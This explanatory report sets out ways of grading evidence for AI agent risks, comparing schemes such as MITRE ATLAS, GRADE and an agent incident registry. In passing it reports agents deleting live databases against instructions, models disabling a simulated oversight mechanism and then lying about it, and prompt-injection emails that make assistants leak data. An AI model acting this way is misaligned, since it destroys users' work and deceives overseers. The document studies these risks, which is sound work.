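# Grading evidence of AI agent risks: incidents, red-team tests and tabletop exercises

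## What an evidence grade says, and what it leaves out

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or changing records, to reach a goal someone gave it. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and look after databases. The evidence for claims about what agents might do wrong varies widely. Some claims rest on events that hurt somebody, others on tests in which experts provoked a failure, and others on exercises in which people talked through an imaginary crisis. An evidence grade is a label that shows what kind of evidence supports a claim and how strongly. It does not show how bad or how likely the harm would be.

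### One claim, three sources of support

Take the claim that an agent deletes a company's live data, meaning the data on which the business is running at that moment.

One such incident occurred in April 2026, when the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026). *Cruce de cables* (Wicho, 2026), apparently about the same event, adds that the loss was temporary and that a questionable cloud set-up contributed to it. In October, an agent with access to a production server erased a finished season of a TV show, destroying months of work, according to *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware). *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) identifies the programme as a Swedish reality competition show. Both outlets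 hedge the story with "reportedly".

If the accounts are right, a loss like this shows that a working business can give an agent enough access to cause damage, and that the agent can then use it destructively before any safeguard stops it. A test cannot show all of that, because the testers choose the set-up. But a loss is a single event, and nobody can rerun the April deletion with different permissions to find out whether the agent, the instruction or the cloud set-up was responsible.

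A red-team test is a planned attempt by experts to make a working AI system fail or misbehave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers build a copy of a company's systems, fill it with dummy records, give an agent a routine tidying job and run it 200 times. The agent deletes the live table in 12 runs. The testers then require a human to approve every deletion, and the number falls to zero. They now know some conditions under which the failure recurs and one change that stops it, which nobody could have learned from the April case. This is a demonstrated capability, meaning that testers have shown the failure can happen without any real party being harmed. The testers still do not know whether any company runs the agent with those permissions, or whether good backups would have limited the damage to an afternoon's lost work.

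A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which people play out their decisions in an invented crisis, usually with no AI system under test. For example, a company's head of operations, lawyer and press officer might work through a scenario in which an agent has deleted the customer database. They might discover that only one employee can revoke the agent's access, and that the backups sit under the same account as the database. Two hundred test runs on dummy records would not have revealed either problem. The exercise is evidence of how badly this company would cope after a deletion, but not that an agent will delete a database, since the deletion was written into the scenario.

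The wording of the claim therefore matters. A threat claim is a statement specific enough to grade. It includes the kind of agent, what the agent does, under what conditions and with what consequence. "Agents are a danger to company data" is too vague. A gradable version is "A coding agent with permission to change a production database deletes live data during a routine task, and the company cannot restore it." If Wicho is right that the April loss was temporary, that case supports all of this claim except that the company cannot restore the data.

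The conditions should also include human oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that pursues goals "with little to no human oversight". For grading, it is better to leave oversight out of the definition and state it in the claim. In the invented test, human approval made the difference between 12 deletions and none.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

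The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has published definitions that sort events by whether harm occurred. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these harms:

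- injury or harm to people's health, mental health included;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The definition of an AI hazard covers the same harms, but requires only that the AI system "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Hazards include near misses, which are events that could have become incidents but did not, and features of a system's design, training or operating context that could lead to harm. On this reading, an agent with an unnecessary permission to delete records is a hazard even before it deletes anything.

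Perset and Aranda count financial loss as harm to property, so the April deletion was an incident if the outage cost the company or its customers money, even though the data came back. If a backup had taken over at once and at no cost, the same deletion would have been a near miss, although the agent would have behaved identically. Whether an event is an incident or a hazard depends on its consequences, which depend partly on luck and on the quality of the backups. A grader who wants to know what agents do should therefore not discard the hazards.

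An agent in ordinary use may cross a limit that its operator set, for instance by reading files it had no permission to read, and harm nobody. Under the OECD's definitions this is at most a hazard, but a grader needs to distinguish an event that happened outside any planned exercise from one that was merely possible. It therefore helps to use "incident" for any event outside a planned exercise in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or to a breach of the limits set for it, and "realized harm" for the narrower set of cases in which a real party suffered the consequence.

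Perset and Aranda also define a serious AI incident, which includes any death, and an AI disaster, which disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. These terms rank harms by severity, regardless of how well documented they are, so a disaster that nobody has seen can rank above a well-documented minor incident.

### Severity, likelihood and confidence

An evidence grade measures neither the probability nor the severity of a harm, which Bengio and colleagues combine to define risk. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* uses the same two components and gives the example of a chemical plant, where the risk from an explosion is greater if many people live nearby.

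A well-evidenced risk can be much less severe than a poorly evidenced one, as two entries in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* show. In the first, a system cited a reduced fare for bereaved passengers that did not exist. The failure is on record, but the harm is small, perhaps part of the price of a ticket. The second is loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Some experts think that outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible, while others dismiss them. The evidence comes largely from laboratories. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. That behaviour falls far short of a system that nobody can stop. The claim about the fare therefore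 earns the higher grade, and anyone who used grades as a list of priorities would put preventing fare errors ahead of preventing loss of control.

Likelihood is also separate from the evidence grade. One well-documented deletion shows that an agent can delete live data. Estimating how often agents do so requires the number of runs or deployments in which deletions could have occurred, which news reports rarely include. That number is known for the invented test, but its rate of 12 in 200 applies to the testers' set-up and may not hold elsewhere.

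Confidence is harder to separate from a grade, because both concern how far to believe something. A grade describes a body of evidence under stated rules, so it shouldn't depend on who applies them, as a person's confidence does. Two graders who apply the same rules to the story of the television season should arrive at the same label, such as "real loss, press reports only", but they may still disagree about whether the agent caused the loss. One has seen agents make similar mistakes, while the other suspects that an employee made the mistake and blamed the software. Each is drawing on background knowledge that the label does not contain. A reader who sees both the label and the judgement can tell which is in dispute.

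These quantities are easily confused, even in careful work. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, classified 499 publicly reported incidents by who suffered what harm. Where a report left it unclear whether anyone had been harmed, they coded the worst case. In one entry, a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and the researchers assumed that the decision was wrong and that the user suffered significantly. This convention is reasonable for cataloguing what can go wrong. For a grader, however, it means that an assumption about severity has filled a gap in the evidence, and that some of the 499 entries may not be realized harms.

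### What grades are for in policy

Governments have to make decisions about AI while the evidence is still coming in, and they need to know what evidence supports each claim. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, repeats a coarse division from the first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025). It separates risks with clear and established evidence of harm from risks whose evidence was growing but unclear. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues, February 2026) calls the evidence base "uneven" and describes the state of knowledge for each risk.

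| Risk | Bommasani and colleagues, June 2025 | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and AI-made sexual imagery | Established | Well-documented cases; little systematic data on prevalence or severity |
| Unreliable output | Established | Documented harms, including misdiagnoses, faulty legal briefs and financial losses |
| Bias and privacy violations | Established | Outside the report's narrower scope |
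| Hacking with AI | Growing but unclear | Strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored attackers use AI; effect on the overall scale and severity of attacks uncertain |
| Biological attacks | Growing but unclear | Models match or beat experts on many relevant tests; effect on real-world risk uncertain |
| Large-scale effects on jobs | Growing but unclear | No effect on overall employment; some decline for early-career workers in exposed occupations |
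| Loss of control | Growing but unclear | Early signs of relevant capabilities, below the level that would enable it |

The second edition omits bias and privacy because it concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, so their absence is not a downgrade. The hacking row changed most. By late 2025 one AI developer had reported an intrusion in which an attacker used its models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the effort. But Bengio and colleagues point out that a rise in recorded attacks could also come from better detection. "AI-enabled hacking" therefore includes at least two claims that deserve different grades: that attackers use AI, and that AI has made attacks more frequent or more damaging. The evidence on unreliability also varies by claim. Single systems have caused documented harm, but evidence that groups of interacting agents fail together in real use remains limited.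 Grading a whole topic hides these differences, which is a good reason to grade individual claims instead.

Grades also go out of date. The second edition draws on work published before December 2025, and AI systems have become much more capable since then. Its entries on hacking and loss of control especially need newer evidence before anyone relies on them.

### Acting before incidents occur

Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early on weak evidence can entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed to the risk.

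Acting early has drawbacks, which are easiest to see in computer security. Attackers and defenders use the same methods to find software flaws, so a broad restriction on AI systems that search for flaws could leave software less safe. Attention is also limited, and Li and colleagues want it to go to existing risks, meaning those that people have already seen cause harm in the real world. They argue that such harms are likely to continue and can accumulate into something worse. They accept some investment in studying existential risks, but hold that effective mitigation today requires understanding how harm arises now.

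Bommasani and colleagues argue that observed harm is only one form of evidence. They write that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm. They would also accept simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with earlier technologies as evidence. They draw another reason not to wait for observed harm from the history of the tobacco industry, where the public record was thin partly because companies controlled the information and suppressed independent research. They are careful not to attribute the same motives to AI companies.

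The nuclear comparison is weaker than it seems, because physicists can calculate what a bomb will do, whereas developers often cannot explain or predict how their own models behave. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, which makes tests a less reliable substitute for incidents. But waiting for the incident record is a poor alternative. Li and colleagues warn that their data are probably not representative, and incident databases seldom include harms that build up slowly without a single triggering event.

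Much of the disagreement depends on whether the claimed harm can be undone and how much the precaution costs. A company can recover from a deleted database if it has good backups, and keeping them under a separate account costs little, so it has no reason to wait for a higher grade before doing so. But in severe loss-of-control scenarios, regaining control may be impossible, so requiring a realized harm as proof would mean waiting for the catastrophe. A government may reasonably act on a low grade in such a case because the harm would be so severe, but that severity should not raise the grade.

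Bommasani and colleagues also recommend policies that produce evidence, such as adverse event reporting, whistleblower protection and access for outside evaluators. These measures are less burdensome than a ban, and the evidence they produce can raise or lower a grade. Incident reports help most with harms that first occur on a small scale, such as deleted databases. If the first incident could be catastrophic, evidence has to come from tests, exercises and theory, and graders have to say plainly how far each can be relied on.

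## Choosing a grading scheme

A grader needs a fixed set of labels before looking at any evidence. Published schemes follow two main designs. A ladder is a single list of levels, and each claim, technique or source gets one level from it. The other design records several facts in separate fields, such as whether anyone suffered harm and whether there was an attacker. A ladder is quicker to apply and read, but it merges several facts into one level.

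### Ladders

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, maintained by the MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit research organisation. In September 2025 MITRE added a maturity level for each technique, meaning the level of evidence behind its use. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), there are three levels:

- **Feasible:** someone has shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
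- **Demonstrated:** the technique has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- **Realized:** a threat actor, meaning someone who attacks on purpose, has used the technique in a real-world incident targeting an AI-enabled system.

ATLAS's top level, "realized", requires an attacker but not a victim. A failed attack can therefore qualify a technique for that level, whereas the April 2026 database deletion cannot, because it apparently involved no attacker. ATLAS has an entry for data destruction through an agent's tools, but it concerns adversaries who use an agent to destroy data. The entry's level doesn't apply to an agent that deletes data during a routine task.

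Levels can also differ within one technique. The data file that MITRE (2026) released in July lists acquiring public AI artifacts as realized, but lists one of its sub-techniques, acquiring datasets, as only demonstrated. A grader who borrows a level from ATLAS should take it from the entry closest to the threat claim.

In 2026 MITRE added a filter that sorts the ATLAS catalogue by maturity. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) say it lets users "better prioritize emerging versus mature threats". A security team with little time might start with the realized techniques, while a team planning next year's tests might look at the feasible ones. Cunningham and Dotter also report that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases, so any maturity level taken from it should be cited with its date.

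The filter is less suitable for judging likelihood. In its February investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, MITRE (2026) described maturity as "a proxy for real-world likelihood". But a technique counts as realized after a single attacker has used it once, so the level cannot separate rare attacks from common ones. In that investigation, MITRE graded data destruction through an agent's tools as demonstrated. PromptRiskDB's *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, a page on an outside site that republishes ATLAS data, lists the technique as realized. If the copy is accurate, MITRE has raised the level since February. That would mean someone had found evidence of a real attack, but it would not show that attacks had become more frequent.

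Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, uses four levels for evidence about attacks on agents:

- **Level A, controlled technical instantiation:** researchers deliberately build an attack mechanism and measure how well it works, ideally publishing their methods or code.
- **Level B, real-system or released-artifact observation:** security-relevant behaviour turns up in software that the researchers have not altered, such as an official model or a public package, but nobody has established malicious intent or how widespread the behaviour is.
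- **Level C, confirmed incident, malicious artifact or real compromise:** a deployed artifact behaves in a verifiably malicious way, user information leaks, or the mechanism compromises or damages a real system outside a laboratory.
- **Level D, hypothesis or policy inference:** someone asserts a capability or motive without a reproducible technical or operational observation.

A separate label, Code M, marks sources that supply only a definition, a mathematical method or background. Matsuoka leaves these out of comparisons of attack evidence.

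Matsuoka's levels are not ranked from strongest to weakest, although Level D is the weakest. Level A covers laboratory work and Level C covers events in the field. Other schemes use the same letters differently. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a comparison of agent security incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reserves Level A for attributable evidence from a primary source, such as a company involved in the incident or a regulator. Its Level B is reputable secondary reporting that clearly attributes the claim, and its Level C is unverified synthesis or inference. A company's confirmation that attackers had stolen its customers' data would be Level A in that scheme but Level C in Matsuoka's, so readers need to know which scheme a grade comes from.

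Matsuoka's coding rules are useful even to a grader who prefers other labels. An attack that succeeds in a controlled environment never counts as an operational incident. A secondary report does not raise the level of the event it describes, so ten articles about the April deletion are still evidence of one deletion. A source supports a step in an attack only if it reports or directly documents that step. Support for each step separately does not show that anyone has carried out the whole sequence.

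The boundary between Level D and Level A also needs a rule, because a threat can appear in many lists before anyone has shown it to work. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) counts a study as an empirical demonstration if it meets four conditions, and 22 studies did. A study must target an agent built on a language model, carry out at least one concrete attack, describe the target, attacker and outcome in enough detail, and release something others can use to check it, such as code or test data.

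Neither ATLAS nor Matsuoka divides tests very finely. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that help to run computer services, arranges test settings on five rungs:

1. static data, which testers analyse offline;
2. replays of past production data;
3. sandboxes, where the agent can use its tools in a controlled copy of a system;
4. shadow mode, where the agent watches live incidents but cannot change anything;
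5. canary production, where it can take narrow, reversible actions on the real system.

A claim may not go beyond the highest level of testing carried out. The hypothetical test from the previous section, with 200 runs on dummy records, would produce a sandbox result. That result could support a claim about what the agent does in the sandbox copy, but not about the company's live service.

Who ran the test also matters. *AgentStripes* (2026), a model for grading an agent's safeguards, puts the developer's own tests at level E3, or at E4 if anyone can rerun them. Level E5a requires an assessor other than the developer, and E5b requires testing by a third party independent of both the developer and the assessor. Each level has a numerical credit that multiplies the safeguard's strength rating, so a strong safeguard that exists only on paper can score as much as an adequate one that assessors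 found in the code. *AgentStripes* therefore reports the rating and the evidence separately alongside the score.

A safeguard that nobody could assess is graded E0 and earns no credit. This rule makes sense for safeguards, because a buyer should not rely on protection that nobody has checked. Applying it to threat claims would be a mistake, because an untested threat would look the same as one that testers had looked for and failed to find.

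### Types of evidence without a ranking

Some schemes describe the kind of evidence without placing one kind above another. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clawed and Dangerous*, reviewed 50 papers about the security of agents and related engineering. They distinguish six evidence types:

- **Survey:** a systematic or semi-systematic review of existing work.
- **Benchmark:** a reproducible set of tests with defined tasks or metrics.
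- **Prototype:** a working system or defence with an experimental evaluation.
- **Empirical study:** a red-team exercise, an audit or a measurement study.
- **Deployment experience:** lessons from real-world operation.
- **Formal model:** a mathematical or logical analysis with explicit guarantees.

These labels help find gaps in a literature. Fifteen of the papers were empirical studies, but only one offered direct deployment experience. The labels are too coarse for grading a single threat claim, because a red-team test on dummy records and an audit of agents in use both count as empirical studies. There is no label for incidents, and the closest is deployment experience.

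Chen and colleagues grade the strength of a finding by how it was published, rating peer-reviewed findings as strongest, laboratory reports as intermediate and findings that appear only in preprints as provisional. Thirty-seven of the 50 papers were preprints, so this rule puts most of the literature in the lowest tier, whether or not the experiments were careful. A grader who has time to read the methods can judge strength more accurately.

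The best type of evidence also depends on the claim. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) sorts security findings by what it takes to establish them. Signature evidence comes from spotting a known pattern, semantic evidence from reasoning about code and similar material, behavioural evidence from interacting with the running system, and statistical evidence from repeated adversarial trials. For example, a company can check whether its agent has permission to delete live data by reading the settings, and repeated trials would add nothing to that answer. To find out whether the agent ever uses that permission during a cleanup job, the company has to run it, and to find out how often, it has to run it many times.

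### Separate fields

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, describe a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events involving agents and other autonomous systems. Each record has many fields, and three of them hold facts that a ladder would merge:

- **Outcome.** This field separates realized harm from demonstrated capability. Even a working attack on a product in use counts only as demonstrated unless it affects a real party.
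- **Disclosure class.** This is the route by which the event became public. It can be an attack or attempt observed in the wild, a safety failure that no adversary triggered, a responsible disclosure of a vulnerability or threat in a product, or a research demonstration.
- **Causal role.** Either the agent acted, the AI system was the target, a human acted on the system's output, or someone merely elicited a response from it.

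Two early cases show why Kumar and colleagues wanted the outcome in a separate field. In July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data. The title of a paper about the Copilot case calls it a "real-world" exploit, but Kumar and colleagues record it as demonstrated because nobody had documented harm to a customer.

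The registry also records how independently the agent acted during the event, regardless of how the product is marketed. The Replit agent counts as semi-autonomous because it issued several consequential commands without approval for each one while working on a task a user had given it. This information is useful because a threat claim should include the degree of human oversight.

Separate fields are useful only to the extent that sources contain the information to fill them. Kumar and colleagues enter "unknown" where a source lacks that information, and the field for the agent's tool access is unknown in all 487 records. The four disclosure classes also don't record how realistic a demonstration was, which is what separates feasible from demonstrated in ATLAS. A grader who needs that distinction could add a field for the test setting, with the five rungs from static data to canary production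 as its values.

*Future-Back Threat Modeling* (2025), a method for organisations that want to test their own security assumptions, divides evidence differently, into four types. Adversary evidence concerns whether anyone has observed or credibly reported the behaviour. Path-feasibility evidence concerns whether the technical and organisational conditions for the attack exist in this organisation. Control-performance evidence shows how the safeguards behave, and observability evidence shows whether the logs are good enough to interpret the result. Observability evidence prevents the common error of concluding that an agent left the data alone when testers recorded no deletions only because the logging had failed.

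### An attack that harmed nobody

The two designs differ most when a real attack causes no harm. For example, an attacker might email a company's customer-service agent a hidden instruction to send back other customers' records. If the agent tries to comply but a mail filter stops the message, no data leaves the company. Of the registry's 110 in-the-wild records, 18 involve no realized harm.

Read literally, MITRE's definition classes the technique as realized because a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident. In the registry, the same event is classed as in the wild, with the agent having acted but harm *not* realized. A reader who doesn't know which scheme "realized" comes from could easily assume, wrongly, that the incident had a victim.

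It helps to vary the story. The table compares the blocked attempt with one that the agent ignored and one that succeeded.

| What the agent did | ATLAS maturity | Registry: disclosure class | Registry: causal role | Registry: outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored the instruction | Realized | In the wild | AI was the target | No realized harm |
| Tried to comply, but the filter stopped it | Realized | In the wild | Agent acted | No realized harm |
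| Sent the records | Realized | In the wild | Agent acted | Realized harm |

MITRE's label correctly records that attackers use the technique, as all three versions show. But a company deciding whether to keep the agent would want to know whether it ignored the instruction, and one deciding whether to pay for the filter would want to know whether the filter worked. The registry's fields distinguish all three versions, though the filter's success would have to go in the separate field for safeguards.

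Matsuoka's ladder is harder to apply here because two graders could agree on every fact and still disagree about the level. One could choose Level C for the blocked attempt because the attacker had compromised a real agent. Another could object that no information leaked and nothing was damaged. Level B also fits poorly, because it is for cases in which nobody has established malicious intent.

Another advantage of separate fields is that someone can usually work out a ladder level from the class, role and outcome, but can't recover those three facts from the word "realized". However, a row of codes is hard to read, so a good compromise is to record the fields and publish a short label made from them by a stated rule. For example, "Real loss, press reports only" combines the outcome with the type of source.

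### Two older models

Medicine and military intelligence faced the same problem long before AI agents existed.

GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation, is a system that medical reviewers use to rate how certain they can be about a treatment's effects. It has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. In its standard form, the study design sets the starting level. Randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, start at high, and observational studies start at low. Reviewers then move the level according to the quality of the evidence. They can lower it for five reasons:

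- the studies have a high risk of bias;
- their results are inconsistent;
- the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question, which GRADE calls indirectness;
- the estimates are imprecise;
- studies with unwelcome results have probably gone unpublished.

Reviewers can raise the certainty rating if the effect is large, if a bigger dose has a bigger effect, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect rather than produced it. They rate the whole body of evidence separately for each outcome, so one treatment can have high-certainty evidence about pain and low-certainty evidence about survival.

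Evidence about agents can be given a starting grade that is then raised or lowered for quality, as in medicine. A careless red-team test should not get the same grade as a careful one just because both are red-team tests. Medicine's ranking of study designs is harder to transfer, because the starting grade has to depend on the claim as well as the source. Randomised trials start high because chance assignment makes the treatment the most likely explanation for a difference between the groups. The invented test is the closest thing to a trial for the claim that human approval stops an agent from deleting data, since the testers changed one condition and compared the results. It should start high for that claim, then drop for indirectness if the claim is about real companies. But the test is no evidence that a business has already lost data in this way, and for that claim a well-documented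 incident should start high.

GRADE also separates the certainty of the evidence from the strength of the recommendation. Doctors may strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence when a patient's life is at risk.

The Admiralty code solves a different problem, which is how to grade reports from people who may be unreliable. British naval intelligence developed it, and NATO forces use a version of it. An analyst gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content.

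| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

If an anonymous account posts that a company's agent deleted the company's records, and the company's customers and hosting provider independently confirm it, the report is F1 because nobody can judge the source but other sources confirm the content. If a usually reliable newspaper says that an agent deleted a database it had no access to, the report might be B5 because the claim is improbable despite the good source. A single trust scale would push both reports towards the middle.

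Rating the source and the information separately is especially useful when the best-informed source has a stake in the story. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* puts a company's account of its own incident at Level A because it is primary and attributable, though the paper acknowledges that participants wrote much of the public record and that its own analysis is not independent. Under the Admiralty code, an analyst could note the company's past reliability and still mark a self-serving detail as doubtful. But the code does not record what kind of event took place. A B2 report might describe a theft, a red-team test or a rumour about either, so the code can supplement the other schemes but not replace them.

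### Where a tabletop exercise would fall

None of these schemes has a level for tabletop exercises. Take the managers' exercise from the previous section, which revealed that the company kept its backups under the same account as the database. Existing labels would treat this exercise in very different ways:

- **ATLAS** has no level for it. Even "feasible" requires someone to have shown that the technique works.
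- **Matsuoka's levels** would make the deletion a Level D hypothesis, because the scenario's writers simply assumed it. Code M is the nearest label for what the managers learned about their backups.
- **The six evidence types** might include it as an empirical study, if the grader regards it as an audit of the company's procedures. It would then share a label with red-team tests.
- **The Agent Incident Registry** would leave it out. No AI system acted, came under attack, produced output that a person used or underwent a test.
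- **GRADE** has no starting level for it, and for the claim that agents delete data the evidence would be extremely indirect.
- **The Admiralty code** could rate the organiser's report of what happened in the room, but not what the exercise implies about agents.

*From Battlefield to Boardroom* (2026) comes closest to providing a level for tabletop exercises. It proposes six grades for the assumptions behind a company's strategy. An assumption is *documented* if current, traceable evidence supports it, and *tested* if the support comes from an operational test, simulation, pilot, audit or independent review. It is *inferred* if it rests on analogous evidence or expert judgement without a direct test, and *asserted* if it lacks sufficient support. The remaining grades, *contradicted* and *unknown*, have no equivalent in ATLAS, and boards should treat "unknown" as a finding.

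A tabletop exercise could be counted as a simulation and graded "tested". That grade is defensible for the claim that the company would struggle to restore its data, especially if someone then checks the backup account. It is wrong for the claim that an agent would delete the data, because no agent took part. The managers' opinions justify at most "inferred" for that claim.

Adding a bottom grade for tabletop exercises would therefore not solve the problem. An exercise may provide quite good evidence about the company but hardly any about the agent, so a low grade would understate the first and overstate the second. *Future-Back Threat Modeling* does not list tabletop exercises among its methods, but their findings fit better in its category of path-feasibility evidence. That category includes organisational conditions, and keeping backups under the wrong account is one such condition.

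### Matching the scheme to the use

| Scheme | What it can express | What it cannot express | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS technique maturity | Whether a technique has worked in research, in a realistic demonstration or for a real attacker | Harm, frequency, failures without an attacker | Choosing which attacks to prepare for |
| Matsuoka's Levels A to D and Code M | Laboratory result, behaviour of a real product, confirmed compromise or mere hypothesis | A clear place for failed attacks | Reviewing research on attacks |
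| Six evidence types of Chen and colleagues | What kind of study a paper contains | Whether one study is stronger than another of the same type | Finding gaps in a literature |
| Agent Incident Registry of Kumar and colleagues | Harm, route to disclosure and causal role, each separately | Tabletop exercises; how realistic a demonstration was | Cataloguing events |
| Six grades in *From Battlefield to Boardroom* | Support, contradiction and missing evidence | The difference between a simulation and an operational test | Briefing a board |
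| GRADE | Certainty of a whole body of evidence, adjusted for quality | A ready-made starting level for incidents, red-team tests or exercises | Reaching an overall grade for one claim |
| Admiralty code | Reliability of a source and credibility of its content, each separately | What kind of event the report describes | Weighing press reports and company statements |

A grader with evidence from incidents, red-team tests and tabletop exercises should start with the registry's three fields and add a fourth for the kind of source, with "tabletop exercise" as one of its values. The grader can add Admiralty ratings for reports that they cannot check directly. GRADE's method is useful at the end, for combining all the evidence for a claim into a single grade.

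With these fields, the entry for the April deletion might be "incident; safety failure; agent acted; temporary loss; press reports only". The entry for the managers' exercise might be "tabletop exercise; no agent under test; backups share an account with the database". Neither entry ranks above the other, because they support different claims.

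## Stating the claim and fixing the rules in advance

After choosing a scheme, graders have to state the exact claim they are grading and decide what evidence will earn each grade. They should do both before they examine the evidence, because someone who already knows the result can usually find a reasonable rule that produces the grade they expected. Pre-registration means publishing or time-stamping the rules and the analysis plan before seeing the results they will cover.

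### From a worry to a threat claim

A worry about agents and company data becomes a threat claim when a grader specifies the agent, action, conditions and consequence. In the earlier example, a coding agent deletes live data during a routine task and the company cannot restore it. This combines a deletion with a failed recovery, which are easier to grade as separate claims. The first is that a business loses the data, or the use of it, for any length of time, and the second is that it loses the data permanently.

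The grader should then ask what would count against the claim. Repeated tests can contradict the claim that agents delete live data by mistake in at least one of every hundred cleanup jobs, but no number of uneventful test runs can refute the claim that they sometimes do so. Two graders with different versions of the claim in mind will disagree even if they accept the same facts.

How narrowly a claim can define the agent depends on the evidence. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, asks researchers to register the exact model version and the date they used it, because a provider can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. Testers can supply these details, but news reports of incidents often omit them, so a claim about incidents has to cover a broader class, such as coding agents. Graders should also decide in advance whether a test of one version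 counts as evidence about its successors.

### How knowing the result can change the grade

Suppose two graders read about the April deletion before they write any rules. One thinks agents are dangerous and decides that two news reports are enough for the top grade. The other works for a company that sells agents and decides that the top grade requires published system logs. Both rules are defensible, and both graders may be honest. Graders can also choose which cases count, for example by leaving out the television season because the agent erased video files rather than database records. Or they can redefine success so that a test run passes if the agent deletes a table and then restores it.

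Vaccaro lists 31 such choices in experiments with AI agents, grouped under seven headings. The table pairs some of these choices with invented equivalents for someone grading the deletion claim.

| Stage | Examples from Vaccaro's list | A similar choice in grading |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Model family and version; computing effort per run | Dismissing a deletion because a newer version has come out |
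| Tools and surroundings | Memory, tools and sandbox settings | Calling a test unrealistic only after the agent has failed it |
| Prompt | Wording, examples and order of instructions | Deciding afterwards that the instruction was too vague |
| Design | Tasks, scenarios and number of runs | Leaving out jobs in which nothing went wrong |
| Handling of responses | Refusals, invalid answers and retries | Counting a crashed run as a safe one |
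| Analysis | Definition of the outcome; statistical test; exclusions | Switching from "deleted" to "permanently lost" |
| Reporting | Selective results and undisclosed pilot studies | Publishing only the rule that gave the preferred grade |

To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro tested whether language models are prone to anchoring, the human tendency to let an initial number influence a later estimate. The experiment had 2,430 versions, which combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the initial number and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting that number, five questions and two rules for outliers. On an index where people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, results ranged from below zero, meaning that estimates moved away from the initial number, to above 1. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and reported a consistent human-like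 bias.

Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who doubt that pre-registration is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes pre-registration more necessary, because researchers can try many versions and publish only one. The argument is even stronger for grading, because rereading a news report under a different rule costs nothing.

Psychology provides some evidence that pre-registration helps. Vaccaro reports that pre-registered studies tend to find smaller effects and more null results than other studies. This is consistent with pre-registration limiting selective reporting, although researchers who pre-register may also be more careful in other ways. In *Reproducibility*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) explain that pre-registration lets reviewers distinguish a prediction from an explanation devised after seeing the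 data. They acknowledge that it can make projects longer and more stressful, and note that AI research venues did not then require it.

### What to register

A registration for grading evidence should cover the claim, the admissible sources, the criteria for each grade, what would raise or lower a grade, how graders will settle disputes, the cut-off date and the planned analysis.

The Agent Incident Registry has a sourcing rule that is easy to copy. Kumar and colleagues included an event only if they could retrieve at least one supporting page and quote a passage from it that established the event. They left 52 leads without such support out of all their statistics. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), which proposes a scoring system for the research practices behind safety claims, has a similar rule. Its coders may use only the paper being scored, its appendices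 and the material it links to, and may not give credit for the authors' reputation.

Navaie also gives borderline cases the lower score unless the paper explicitly meets the higher standard. This rule is fair to readers of safety research because it makes researchers responsible for documenting their work. For threat claims, however, it can make a danger look less well supported than it is. Graders can still use the rule if they state it where readers will see it.

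It helps to write the rules for raising and lowering grades as "if" statements. In one of Vaccaro's examples, if a model gets fewer than 20 per cent of pilot questions right, the researchers will give it a fixed amount of extra context. A grader might write, "If logs show that an employee issued the deletion command, the incident no longer counts."

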